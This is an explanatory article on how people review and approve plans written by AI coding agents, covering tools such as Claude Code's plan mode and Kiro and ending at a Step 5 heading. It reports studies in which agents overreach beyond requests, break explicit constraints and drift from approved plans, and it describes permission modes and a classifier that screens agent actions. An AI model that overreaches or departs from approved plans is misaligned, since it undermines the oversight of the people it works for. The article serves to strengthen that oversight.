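# Human approval of plans and specifications written by AI agents

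## What it means to approve an agent's plan

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools along the way. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, read and edit the files of a software project and run commands on the developer's machine, using the result of each step to choose the next. The user types a sentence or a page of instructions, and the agent may then work for minutes or hours. Many products therefore include an approval step near the start, in which the agent writes a plan and must wait for a person to accept, edit or reject it before continuing.

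The reviewer reads a plan, a specification, or often a mixture of the two. A plan lists the steps the agent proposes to take. A specification, or spec, describes what the finished work must do, whatever the steps. "Add a status column to the customer table" belongs in a plan, while "a customer who has closed an account can no longer log in" belongs in a spec. Either one is a draft until somebody approves it. Some teams deliberately keep the two separate. In a course on its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic has the engineer give the agent one file with the intent and another with the spec, then ask for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will verify it. When a plan has no separate spec, the reviewer has to work out from the steps what the finished product will do.

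### Intent, request, draft and work

Approving an agent's plan involves four things that can differ from one another. The intent is what the person wants, including whatever they leave unsaid. The request is what they typed. The draft is the agent's written proposal, and the work is what the agent does after approval.

Nobody types out everything they want, so a request normally omits some of the user's intent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) notes that the request "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated. The model fills the gaps with reasonable assumptions, some of which turn out wrong, and the user often finds out only deep into the implementation. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent that the agent "can infer intent, but it can't read your mind".

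A misreading is a difference between the draft and what the person intended, whether or not the draft matches the wording of the request. A draft can follow every word of a request and still miss what the person wanted. It can also go well beyond the request and be right, if the agent correctly guessed an unstated wish.

The person who approves a plan may not be the person whose intent it should match. When a feature starts with a customer's demand, the *Requirements-First Workflow* for Amazon's coding agent Kiro advises the team to check the written requirements with that customer. An engineer who approves them alone is comparing them with a second-hand account of what the customer wants. The intent may also be incomplete. Anthropic suggests that for larger features users let the agent interview them first, since its questions can cover things they have not yet considered. If a draft settles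 a point the user had no view on, the agent has not really misread the intent, and the user still has to decide that point.

### A running example

The following case is invented. The owner of a small online shop types to her coding agent: "Let customers delete their accounts." Customers have been asking her to erase their data, as data-protection law in many countries entitles them to do, and that is what she means. After an erasure the shop should no longer hold personal data about the customer that the law requires it to remove, wherever that data sits. The agent explores the project and presents this draft:

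1. Keep every customer record in the database, because deleting a customer record also deletes that customer's invoices.
2. Add a status column to the customer table, with the values "active" and "deactivated".
3. Set all existing customers to "active".
4. Add a "Delete my account" button to the account settings page.
5. Ask for the customer's password and a confirmation.
6. On confirmation, set the status to "deactivated" and end the customer's open sessions.
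7. Refuse later logins from deactivated accounts.
8. Leave deactivated customers out of the staff's customer search.
9. Email the customer to confirm the deletion.
10. Add a screen on which support staff can restore a deactivated account.
11. Write automated tests for the button, the login refusal and the restore screen.
12. Update the help pages.

This is respectable engineering, but it departs from what the owner wants in four ways, one for each kind of misreading.

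Substitution means that the draft replaces the intended goal with a different one. Here the agent proposes to deactivate accounts. The customer can no longer log in, but the name, address and order history stay in the database. The change is hard to notice from the wording, since many websites use "delete" for this sort of closure. The button uses the owner's word, and the email in step 9 wrongly confirms a deletion.

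An omission is something the person wants that the plan leaves out. The shop sends its newsletter through an outside mailing service, which keeps its own copy of customers' names and email addresses, and no step in the plan deals with that copy. Because no line in the plan shows the fault, the owner can notice it only if she remembers the mailing service herself.

The restore screen in step 10 is an addition, meaning something in the draft that the person did not want. Some unrequested extras are harmless or even welcome, and the welcome ones are not misreadings. The restore screen directly conflicts with the person's intent, because the shop has not erased an account if staff can bring it back.

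A false premise is a wrong statement in the draft about the existing system, on which later steps rest. Step 1 contains the claim that deleting a customer record also deletes its invoices, but in this shop's database the invoices survive. Unlike the other three faults, this one can't be found by comparing the plan with the owner's wishes, so somebody has to check how the database behaves. The error is serious because steps 2 and 3 and most of what follows depend on it. If the claim were true, keeping the record would be a sensible way to protect the invoices, so a reviewer who trusts step 1 will find the deactivation well argued.

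Correcting one of these faults does not correct the others. If the owner insists on real deletion, the restore screen has no purpose and the agent will probably drop it, but the copies at the mailing service remain. If a developer corrects the claim about invoices, the agent no longer has a reason to keep the records, but it still has no information about legal erasure.

### An approval step in full: Claude Code's plan mode

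Plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a simple, well-documented approval step. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as one of six permission modes, which set what the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, the agent may only read without asking. Another mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for many users, the agent may do everything while a second model, the classifier, checks actions in the background. A bypass mode removes nearly all of the checks.

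The user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab, putting "/plan" in front of a prompt, or setting an option when starting the program. A team can also make it the default for a project's terminal sessions. In plan mode, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes its plan, but it does not edit the source code. Because shell commands can do more than read, the classifier reviews them during planning. Where auto mode is unavailable, the user must instead approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. In terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, neither check applies to planning commands, and Claude Code does not block edits before approval.

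When the plan is ready, Claude Code displays it and asks how to proceed. It offers three answers:

| Answer | Effect on the plan | How later work runs |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| "Yes, and use auto mode" | Approves it | The agent acts without routine prompts, under the classifier's checks |
| "Yes, manually approve edits" | Approves it | The user reviews each edit individually |
| "No, keep planning" | Leaves it as a draft | The agent stays in plan mode, and the user tells it what to change |

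The first option in the approval menu depends on the session. If auto mode is unavailable, the option is "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it offers to switch to bypass mode, with no further prompts. Choosing the first option can therefore give the agent very different amounts of freedom. A setting adds another option that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation from the agent's context, which is the text available to the model when it acts.

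Besides approving or rejecting a plan, the user can edit it. Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can delete step 10 or rewrite step 1 before the agent proceeds. Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, and the September page described it as the way to leave without approving anything. In a later copy, Anthropic adds that Shift+Tab approves the plan when the approval prompt is open, and that the user should press Esc first. Someone who learnt the shortcut as an exit could therefore approve a plan by accident.

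When the user approves a plan, the session immediately leaves plan mode and switches to the permission mode that goes with the chosen answer, and the agent starts editing. Each approval therefore decides both whether the plan is right and how closely the user wants to watch the agent carry it out. A user can be confident about one and quite unsure about the other.

Suppose the shop owner chooses auto mode. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks actions that escalate beyond the request, that target unrecognised infrastructure or that seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Ordinary file edits inside the project folder do not go to the classifier, and the status column and the restore screen are both edits of this kind. The classifier does block changes to a live database by default, so it might well stop the agent there, but it would stop a correct plan at the same point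 for the same reason. Manual approval gives the owner more chances to notice a problem, one edit at a time, and she can interrupt the agent whenever she likes. But only at the plan prompt does Claude Code show her the whole proposal and ask her to approve or reject it.

### Tools that stage the approval

Other tools split the approval into stages, so the user reviews the specification before the plan. One is Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub that works with many coding agents. When GitHub launched it in 2025, the process had four phases. The user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a detailed spec. The user then supplies the preferred technology and the constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan, breaks it into small tasks and carries them out. At each checkpoint the user checks whether the spec captures what they want and looks for omissions. GitHub's *Quick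 Start Guide* now gives a shorter path of five commands for small features and a full path of nine. One of the extra commands asks the user about anything underspecified and writes the answers into the spec. Another produces a checklist on the quality of the requirements, and only the reviewer is supposed to tick its items. Before the agent starts to build, it looks for unticked boxes and asks whether to proceed if it finds any. The toolkit's own commands maintain a separate built-in checklist, so not all the ticks come from a person. The user accepts a stage by running the command for the next one.

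Kiro works in three phases, requirements, design and tasks, and keeps a file for each. It writes each requirement in a fixed pattern, WHEN something happens THE SYSTEM SHALL do something. Kiro's makers ask the user to check the requirements for completeness, add missing cases and confirm them before the tool generates a design. For the shop, one line might run "WHEN a customer confirms the deletion THE SYSTEM SHALL set the account to deactivated". The owner would then see in one sentence that deactivation had replaced deletion, before any mention of database columns. The pattern makes a requirement clear and testable but not necessarily correct, since a test for that sentence would pass although the account had only been deactivated. A button in the editor lets the user comment on exact passages and send all the comments together, and an optional check looks for ambiguities, conflicts and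 gaps before design begins. In one regional copy of the guide, Kiro's makers tell the user to give detailed feedback on the design or just type something like "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Kiro also has a mode called Quick Spec, which asks its clarifying questions at the start and then produces the same three files with no approval between them. Kiro's makers recommend it for well-understood features and advise explicit review where requirements are critical, as in compliance-sensitive work, which would include legal erasure.

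Research agents, which search and read many sources and then write a report, use a lighter form of plan approval. In Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user submits a question and the Gemini assistant shows a research plan with two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research". The report usually takes about five to ten minutes. A page from AI Engineer on a 2025 conference talk about the product describes the start button as the handoff from proposal to execution. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a preview version for developers, called "collaborative planning". Mistakes are mostly less serious than with code. A research agent that misreads the question typically wastes ten minutes of the user's time and produces a report on the wrong subject, while a coding agent that misreads its task leaves changes to a system that someone has to find and undo.

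### What an approval is for

People use the approval step for three purposes, and product documentation tends not to distinguish them. *Plan Mode*, xAI's guide to its coding agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements, ambiguous architecture and high-impact restructures. When requirements are unclear, the person needs to check that the agent has understood what they want. When the architecture is ambiguous, they need to choose among approaches that would all serve the same goal. A high-impact restructure needs authorisation, because somebody with the standing to accept the risk should do so before the agent changes anything.

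Products emphasise different purposes for plan approval. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that proposes planning when a task has several valid approaches with significant tradeoffs, and Spec Kit lets the user ask for several versions of a plan to compare. Claude Code's menu, with its permission modes, is largely about authorisation, although Anthropic recommends plan mode to avoid solving the wrong problem.

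The three purposes of approval require different things from the reviewer. Choosing among approaches takes technical judgement, and authorising action takes authority and a sense of what could break. Catching a misreading takes knowledge of the owner's intent, which a skilled engineer who has never spoken to the owner may lack. Usage figures do not separate the three purposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, against 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. But a user who understood the plan and would prefer another library also rejects it by answering "No, keep planning", so the 39% does not measure how many misreadings users caught.

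Catching a misreading has to come first, because choosing well between two approaches is of little use if both build the wrong thing. The shop's draft would do well on the other two purposes. A developer reviewing the approach would find the status column simple and conventional. A developer reviewing the risk would be glad that none of the twelve steps destroys data, and would probably be happier to authorise this draft than a correct one, in which the agent would delete customer records.

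## Getting a draft that can be reviewed

The shop owner can read her agent's twelve steps in a minute or so. Other drafts run to a thousand lines, and some agents hand over a finished plan without asking the user any questions. A reviewer's chance of noticing that the agent misread the request therefore depends partly on how long the draft may be, whether the agent raises its doubts beforehand, who writes the first version and what the draft has to contain.

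### One document for two readers

The agent that carries out a plan and the person who approves it need different things from it. If the owner picks the approval option that clears the planning conversation, the agent has only the plan and the project's files to work from. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* requires an execution plan to be self-contained, so that an agent could restart from the plan alone. For the shop, that would mean including file names, the exact change to the customer table, the commands that run the tests and the results to expect. Hardly any of this helps the owner decide whether she meant deactivation, and she has to read past it to find the step where the agent chose deactivation.

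Dexter Horthy runs HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for teams working with coding agents. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025), he ranks incorrect information as the worst fault an agent's context can have, followed by missing information and then too much noise. Although he also wants the context kept small, his ranking implies that a writer who is unsure whether the agent needs a detail should include it. But a human reviewer needs time to read each added line, and a line about file names takes as long as one about erasing data.

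Reading times for agent-written documents are hard to find, but *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) gives one incidentally. The researchers used a coding agent to help sort free-text survey answers. In each of eight rounds the agent wrote a document of around 300 to 700 lines with observations and suggestions, and one of the researchers went through it, accepting some suggestions and rejecting or changing others. This typically took him one to three hours, and the team found it exhausting. If the shortest documents took the shortest time, he managed roughly 230 to 300 lines an hour, and a 1,000-line plan would take him three to four and a half hours. The comparison is loose, since these were not plans and he was writing replies as he read, but anyone who approves a plan carefully also has to stop and make decisions.

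One option is to write two documents. A developer who blogs at slhck.info (2026) keeps detailed handoff files inside the project, which agents update as they work, and a short summary on a task board that describes the work, its status and the next step. An agent can write the summary, which links back to the long file. The developer uses it to pick up work again after a few days away, and it seems well suited to that. It is weaker for approval, because an agent that writes the long plan first and then summarises it also decides what the reviewer sees. The alternative is to write the short document first, have a person correct it, and only then let the agent expand it into a plan. HumanLayer settled on that order after trying something else.

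### Horthy's change of mind

Horthy's 2025 advice came from working with a very productive colleague who submitted 2,000-line changes every few days. Horthy could not keep reading them all carefully, but he could read 200 lines of a well-written plan. HumanLayer therefore split each task into research, planning and implementation. The first two steps each produced a written file, and the people on the team put their effort into those files. Horthy argued that one bad line in a plan can produce hundreds of bad lines of code, and that a mistake in the research about how the existing system works can produce thousands. He largely stopped reading code, though he still read the tests closely. He also valued the files because they kept the team aware of how the product was changing, which he cared about more than catching bugs.

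Horthy set an agent to research a bug in BAML, a programming language with a 300,000-line codebase he had never worked in. The agent wrongly concluded that it was not a bug. Horthy caught the error when he read the research file, before it reached a plan. He threw the file out and started another with more guidance, and a maintainer approved the resulting fix the next morning. In another project, he and a colleague spent seven hours trying to remove a dependency and failed, because the agent had not followed the chain of dependencies far enough and wrongly assumed that they could move certain pieces of code without trouble. Neither of them knew that codebase well, and Horthy concluded that such work probably needs at least one person who does.

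In *No Vibes Allowed*, Horthy (2025) taught the same three steps to a conference audience, and HumanLayer was rolling them out to companies with, by his count, thousands of engineers. By then his own team was in trouble. In *Closing the gap* (2026), a podcast from Qodo, which sells AI code review, he says the team stopped reading code in August 2025, relied on good specs, and after about five months found the code terrible and hard to work in. They replaced almost all of the product, and his co-founder spent about two weeks typing code by hand to get the foundations right.

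Horthy gives a fuller diagnosis in Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?*, an interview on the site of a firm that invests in developer tools. A plan of 1,000 lines tended to produce about 1,000 lines of code, so reading the plan saved reviewers no work. Agents also departed from the plans. Horthy told Qodo's hosts that the final code differed from the plan by about 20% because the plan was vague in places or wrong, and the reviewer then had to keep both versions in mind. "I was wrong," he told Heavybit, and he now advises, "Don't read the plans. Please read the code."

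This is a founder's recollection of what happened in a team of three, and he was selling a workflow both before and after he changed his advice. Nobody ran the two methods side by side. He regretted the quality of the code, but does not report that the agents built features nobody had asked for. His experience is strong evidence against reading a plan instead of the code, but weaker evidence against reading a plan to check whether the agent understood the request. The shop owner couldn't follow his new advice anyway, because she doesn't read code.

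The reversal is also smaller than the slogan suggests. In 2025 the case for plans was that people could read 200 lines instead of 2,000. That advantage disappeared once the plans were as long as the code. Horthy still wanted reviewers to read something much shorter than the code, so he looked for a different document.

### Getting the agent to ask first

When HumanLayer took its method to other companies, engineers who had spent time learning it did very well, but the colleagues they passed it on to often did not. The team looked into why and found that the agent's planning prompt contained more than 85 instructions, including those that mattered most for review, which were to present design options to the user and get feedback before writing the plan. According to Heavybit's interview, the agent skipped these steps for about half of users and returned a finished plan with every decision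 already made.

Users who got good results had added one sentence asking the agent to work back and forth with them, starting with its open questions and an outline. Horthy found himself reminding enterprise engineers in workshops to include that sentence, which he calls embarrassing, and he blames the tool rather than the users. He says that leading models consistently follow only about 150 to 200 instructions, a figure his co-founder took from published research, and that the planning prompt and the rest of the context together exceeded that limit. This explanation is plausible, but the interview contains no test of it.

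A user cannot tell from a finished plan alone whether the agent had no doubts or failed to raise them. An approval step such as Claude Code's plan mode does not make the agent ask questions first, so a user who wants them should ask for them explicitly, near the start rather than at the end of a long list of standing instructions.

The team found a second fault earlier in the process. A skilled engineer would turn a task into specific questions about the codebase, but most people pasted the whole task into the research step. Because the agent then knew what they wanted to build, it returned opinions about how to build it instead of facts about what existed. In the shop, "What happens to a customer's invoices when the database deletes the customer record?" has a checkable answer. Given "Let customers delete their accounts", an agent is likely to return a design, and any claim about invoices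 will appear as a reason for that design.

HumanLayer replaced its three steps with seven, each with fewer than 40 instructions: questions, research, design, structure, plan, worktree (setting up a separate copy of the project to work in) and implement. People now review two short documents, one from the design step and one from the structure step. In the design discussion, which is about 200 lines long, the agent describes the current state, the desired end state, the patterns it found in the existing code, the decisions it considers settled and its remaining questions. The structure outline, which is about two pages long, gives the order of the work and how to check each phase. The long plan comes afterwards and is for the agent to read.

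Horthy told Qodo's hosts that a 200-line design document goes with a change of about 2,000 lines, which restores the ratio he had in mind in 2025. Itamar Friedman, Qodo's chief executive, objected that anyone who specifies every rule and every error case is practically writing code. Horthy agreed, and said that if a specification takes as long to read as the code would, the reviewer should read the code. The document is useful only if it is much shorter, because then the reviewer is making decisions at a higher level.

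Horthy says his team concentrates on what it can do before the code exists, with the goal that most changes need less than 5% rework. His rough impression is that 50% of a change needs rework when users let agents run unsupervised. Qodo's summary of the episode presents these figures as a reduction achieved by the 200-line document, but neither comes from a before-and-after measurement. Design review isn't compulsory at HumanLayer, but Horthy nearly always sends his design documents to his chief technology officer, because 200 lines are easy for a colleague to tear apart and easy for him to change. Once he has written the code, got the tests to pass and polished the result, he is attached to it and does not want to hear about changes.

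Adding review points can leave tasks waiting for reviewers. In about September 2025 HumanLayer built an automated version of its process in which each task waited for a person after the research and again after the plan. The team assigned most of its backlog to agents, and 40 tasks that had been waiting to be done were then waiting for someone to review their research. In a later Heavybit interview, *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy says he thinks teams lack a shared place to work on design documents the way they now work on code, which he describes as a GitHub for everything that happens before the code.

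### Who writes the first version

Even when an agent asks good questions, the person is still reacting to someone else's account of the work. The person can instead write something first. Ball argues for this in *Making a plan*, writing about human engineers. To plan a website feature that lets users upload a profile picture, he writes one line for the goal, a list of tasks and a list of open questions. While writing, he notices that he doesn't know what should happen to the old picture when a user uploads a new one. He reckons that without the plan he would have run into this on the second day of programming. The list is useful afterwards for splitting up the work, but he most values the thinking that went into it. An agent that drafted the plan for him would save him the typing, but it would also remove that chance to notice the gap.

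Ververs and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about how humans and agents should divide the work. They received 242 usable responses, 171 of them from people who use coding agents at least monthly. Among those users, 83% would have the human wholly or mainly decide what a task must achieve for its result to be acceptable. For the ideas in a specification or plan, only 54% lean towards the human, while 31% would share the work about equally and 15% lean towards the agent. Among developers who don't use agents, 72% lean towards the human for these ideas. The respondents came through the researchers' own networks and LinkedIn groups, and most of those who named a country work in Germany. The researchers claim only rough validity for the numbers.

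The survey item about specifications excluded writing the document, so the survey does not show who writes the first version or whether anything improves when the person does. The study's evidence on that point is testimony, mostly from four well-known programmers whose 2025 writings the researchers analysed before the survey. Simon Willison finds code much easier to review when it started from his own specification, because he has already decided what to solve and how, and only has to check that the code does it. He is describing finished code, but the same should hold for a draft. Armin Ronacher does his system design himself and uses the agent as a sounding board whose answers he need not trust. Mitchell Hashimoto works out the plan interactively with the agent. Peter Steinberger disagrees with settling the design first, at least for visual work. He seldom has a complete picture of what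 he wants, so he gives the agent a deliberately thin request and works out what he wants by changing the result.

Steinberger's method is reasonable where the user can see a mistake on the screen and little is lost if an attempt is wrong. But the shop owner would see a working button and a login that fails as it should, and she could not tell from the screen that the addresses were still in the database.

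She cannot write a plan like Ball's, because she doesn't know what tables the shop has. She can describe the result she wants: "Once a customer has deleted the account, we hold no personal data about them that the law doesn't make us keep." Her request then includes erasing the data, and a draft that proposes deactivation contradicts it. Writing the sentence may also make her wonder where else the shop keeps customers' addresses. Someone in her position can sensibly write the goal herself and leave the steps to the agent.

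### A one-page draft

HumanLayer's design discussion is a good starting point for what a draft should show, but as Horthy describes it, it has no place for the options the agent rejected or for what the work will leave alone. A reviewer who doesn't know the code needs both. "Mark the account as deactivated" looks like a technical detail unless the draft adds "instead of deleting the record". The draft should also list assumptions separately. For unfamiliar work, one respondent quoted by Ververs and colleagues wanted the agent to present its evidence, its assumptions and a few decisions that matter, and complained about agents that ask questions the project's own files could answer.

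The page below is an untested suggestion with five parts: the goal restated, decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, assumptions, exclusions and open questions. The entries are what the agent in the shop might have written in response to the owner's original one-line request, including its misreadings.

| Part | Entry |
| :-- | :-- |
| Goal, restated | After a customer confirms, that customer can no longer log in, and staff no longer find the account in the customer search. The customer's name, address and order history stay in the database. |
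| Decisions | 1. Keep the customer record and mark it "deactivated". Rejected: deleting the record, because the customer's invoices would go with it. 2. Give support staff a screen for restoring accounts. Rejected: making closure permanent, because customers may change their minds. The request did not mention restoring. |
| Assumptions | Deleting a customer record also deletes its invoices. Basis: the agent inferred this from the code and has not tried it. |
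| Exclusions | The work covers the shop's website and its own database. It does not touch backups or any outside service that holds customer data. |
| Open questions | Should staff be able to restore an account indefinitely, or only for a set period? May a customer with an unpaid order delete the account? |

The goal describes the shop after the change and avoids the word "delete". If an agent only repeats the request, the owner will agree with the sentence whatever the agent intends to build. It is worth telling the agent to restate the goal in other words and to mention what stays as well as what changes.

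The reason for rejecting an alternative often includes a claim about the existing system. The invoices therefore appear twice, once as a reason and once as an assumption with its basis. A developer can see from the basis which claim to test. If the agent has already tried the deletion on a copy of the database, it can say so there. In this shop, that test would have forced the agent to drop the claim.

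The exclusions do not name the mailing service. An agent that never looked for outside services can't list them. It can only state where its own work stops. The owner still has to remember the newsletter, though the phrase "any outside service that holds customer data" may remind her. Assumptions have a similar limit, because the agent can only list those it recognises as assumptions. The open questions should be ones that only the owner can answer. From the first one here, she also learns that a deleted account can come back, which she may not have known.

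This page is longer than the twelve steps it replaces. For a small change, it gives the reviewer more useful things to read, but it is shorter only for larger changes. A large change involves more decisions than one page can hold, so the agent has to choose which to show. Dividing the work into parts that each fit on a page avoids some of that. Users increasingly involve the agent in the dividing as well. The four programmers from 2025 did it themselves, whereas in the survey, 43% would leave splitting work into reviewable chunks mainly or wholly to the agent, and 27% mainly or wholly to the human.

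File names, commands and the order of the steps belong in the plan, which the agent should write only after the owner has corrected the page. If the agent writes both at once and the owner then insists on real deletion instead of deactivation, somebody has to make sure that every part of a long plan changes.

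## Checking the draft against the request

The shop owner could read the agent's twelve lines once from top to bottom, as most people probably would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who check the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent will follow the plan. If they overlook a misreading of the request in the plan, they may not notice it until the feature is in use.

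A more careful review has six steps. The reviewer writes down the goal and some examples before opening the draft, marks where each statement came from, tests the statements the agent supplied, reads back from the request to the draft, checks the agent's claims about the existing system, and then decides what to do with the draft. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. Software engineers developed the ideas in it before AI agents existed, for documents written by people.

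### Reviewers who have to produce something

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) drew on a US Navy project to rebuild the flight software of the A-7E aircraft. In a conventional review of the time, reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead and read what they could, often very little. The designers then presented the design to a large meeting and waited for questions. Parnas and Weiss thought such reviews missed many errors because important decisions were buried in detail, most reviewers did not know all the goals of the design, and anyone unsure could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

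Parnas and Weiss replaced the review meeting with questionnaires that a reviewer could answer only by studying the documents. If a questionnaire asks whether some assumption justifies a function, the reviewer can write "yes" without having read anything. Parnas and Weiss instead asked, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?", so the reviewer had to find the assumptions and name them. They also gave each reviewer a limited job suited to what that person knew, and asked a few people to look at the whole design in case the questionnaires had left out an important question. They say they found many more errors this way, but they give no counts, and they were judging their own method.

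The shop owner can use this wording to ask, "Which line removes the customer's postal address from the database?" and find that no line in the plan does. If the question were "Does this plan delete the account?", it would be easy to answer yes, because the plan has a button with that label.

In scenario-based reading, the reader follows a procedure, first building something from the document and then answering questions about it. Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, developed a version for requirements documents in which each reader takes the position of someone who will later depend on the document. A reader acting as a tester makes up tests for every requirement, one acting as a developer sketches a design, and one acting as a user writes a manual. While writing tests, the tester also asks whether an implementer could interpret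 the requirement differently and whether the requirement makes sense given what the tester knows about the application.

In trials by Basili and colleagues with NASA developers, individual readers found about 30% more of the planted errors than usual in one pair of documents, but no more than usual in another. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, readers given a scenario did about 35% better than readers given a checklist or no set method, and readers with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Having readers produce something may therefore work better than giving them a list of things to look for.

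These methods can miss the error when the agent that wrote the document misread the request. A tester working from line 6 of the shop's draft would check that login is refused after the deletion is confirmed. The draft would pass, because the test comes from the same misreading. Basili and colleagues met a related difficulty in their pilot run. Each of their documents opened with a general description of the system, followed by precise requirements, some of them deliberately wrong. After the pilot, they decided that the general description had to be absolutely correct so that readers had some basis for their decisions. The agent wrote every line of the owner's draft, so she has to write such a description herself.

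### Step 1: write the goal and three examples first

An acceptance example is a concrete case together with the result the person expects. Before she opens the draft, the owner writes down her goal, that after a deletion the shop holds no personal data about the customer that the law doesn't make it keep. She then adds three examples:

- Ana has an account and has never ordered anything. After she deletes it, nobody at the shop can find her name, email address or postal address.
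- Ben bought a lamp in March. After he deletes his account, the shop still has his invoice, which tax law obliges it to keep, and nothing else about him.
- Carla gets the newsletter. After she deletes her account, she receives no more newsletters and her address is on no mailing list.

The owner chose Ana as the ordinary customer and Ben because two duties conflict in his case. She came up with Carla by imagining a complaint she would hate to get, from a customer who had deleted her account but was still receiving the shop's newsletter. The number three isn't based on research, but if she had used only one example, it would probably have been Ana, whose case doesn't involve the newsletter.

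She should do this before reading the draft, because it opens with a plausible reason for keeping every customer record. Once she accepts that reason, she might not write down that Ana's address should disappear. This takes perhaps ten minutes. It will take longer if she doesn't know what should happen to Ben's invoice and has to ask her accountant, but somebody has to settle that question anyway.

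Developers who do something similar usually do it earlier. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and then analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. One participant usually writes down the situation, the success criteria and the cautions. A developer on Reddit recommends starting a new feature by writing "the example you wish worked" and having the agent build toward it. If the owner had put Ana, Ben and Carla in her request, the agent might not have proposed deactivation. Writing these examples at review time is second best, but she can still use them to reject a bad draft.

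### Step 2: mark where each statement came from

The owner now gives every statement in the draft one of three marks. "Asked for" means she can point to the words in her request. "Inferred" means the agent took the statement to follow from the request. "Chosen" means the request left the matter open and the agent decided it.

| Mark | Lines of the draft |
| :-- | :-- |
| Asked for | 4 (a button with which customers delete their accounts) |
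| Inferred | 5 (password and confirmation), 6 (set the status to "deactivated"), 7 (refuse later logins), 8 (hide the customer from the staff's search) |
| Chosen | 1 (keep every record), 2 and 3 (the status column), 9 (confirmation email), 10 (restore screen), 11 (tests), 12 (help pages) |

She is most likely to mismark line 6. It describes the step where the account supposedly goes away, so it feels like what she asked for, but her request uses the word "delete" and line 6 uses "deactivated". If she marks a line as asked for only when its words match her request, she will notice the difference. Confusing inferred lines with chosen ones matters less, since she will test both.

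Only one line in twelve covers something she asked for, but that alone is no cause for alarm, because a useful plan will contain many details that people seldom specify in a request. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Implementation steps appeared in 54 of them, files and locations in 46, and testing in 40. One project supplied 66 of the files, so the counts mostly reflect that project's habits.

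Marking twelve lines takes a couple of minutes, but marking a plan of a thousand lines would take hours. In a long plan, the reviewer can mark only the statements about what people can see or do, what data the system keeps, and the reasons for either. If a one-page draft lists decisions and assumptions separately, some of the marking is already done. The agent could also mark its own draft, but an agent that took "delete" to mean "deactivate" may well mark line 6 as asked for.

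### Step 3: test what the agent inferred and chose

The owner checks the inferred lines by following an example through the draft. Ana clicks the button and types her password. The shop sets her status to "deactivated", ends her sessions and refuses her next login. Her postal address is still in the customer table, so the example fails and the owner finds the substitution.

When an agent substitutes its own goal for the one requested, the new goal tends to look reasonable, so the reviewer needs an example to test it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected. In 27% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, mostly by acting on a plausible reading of an incomplete request. In one case the developer wanted to move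 between numbered pages, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The logs cover whole sessions rather than plans alone, but an agent can make the same sort of guess while planning.

For each chosen line, the owner needs to know what would go wrong if she struck it out. She can test the password in line 5 the same way. Without it, anyone at a shared computer could delete a customer's account, so she keeps it. None of her examples fails today without the tests in line 11, but they add protection for little effort. The email in line 9 is useful, but if the shop really erases the data, it must send the email before it loses the address. The owner can see that the restore screen is the addition, because it makes Ana's example fail and removing it breaks none of the examples.

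Noticing something the agent added can also help the reviewer find something it substituted. Tang and colleagues classed 10% of the episodes as overreach, meaning the agent went beyond what the developer had requested, and in 39% of those the agent had also misread the developer's intent. An owner who overlooked "deactivated" in line 6 could still catch it by reading line 10 and asking how staff would get a deleted account back.

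### Step 4: read from the request to the draft

So far the owner has gone through the draft line by line, but even a perfect review of this kind can miss a requirement that the draft omits. She therefore lists what the request, the goal and the examples require, and writes beside each item the number of the line that provides it.

| What has to be true afterwards | Lines that provide it |
| :-- | :-- |
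| Customers can delete their accounts themselves | 4, 5 and 6, if "deactivated" counts |
| Ana's personal data is gone from the shop's database | none |
| The shop still has Ben's invoice | 1, by keeping everything |
| Carla's address is on no mailing list | none |

The empty cell beside Ana reveals the substitution again. The one beside Carla reveals the omission, which no other step in the procedure would reliably expose. Parnas and Weiss argued more generally that engineers need redundant information to detect errors. Their designers listed assumptions separately from the functions that relied on them, so a mismatch could reveal a missing function. The owner's examples provide the same redundancy, with the advantage that the agent did not write them.

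She can use the comparison to find only omissions of things on her list. If she had not thought of Carla, the second column would have had one fewer empty cell, and she would have missed the gap. She is more likely to catch such gaps if she asks who else holds data about her customers. She can look through the shop's bills for the last month, since the mailing service, the payment company and the parcel carrier presumably all charge her. That might take fifteen minutes, and she will only need to do it once.

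Reading in this direction also catches plainly stated requirements that the agent failed to meet. In 38% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent broke an explicit constraint, which was the most common complaint. Their study provides much less evidence about omissions. None of its seven main categories is specifically for something left out, and the researchers counted only breakdowns that a developer had objected to in the conversation, which excludes omissions that the developer never noticed.

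### Step 5: check claims about the existing system

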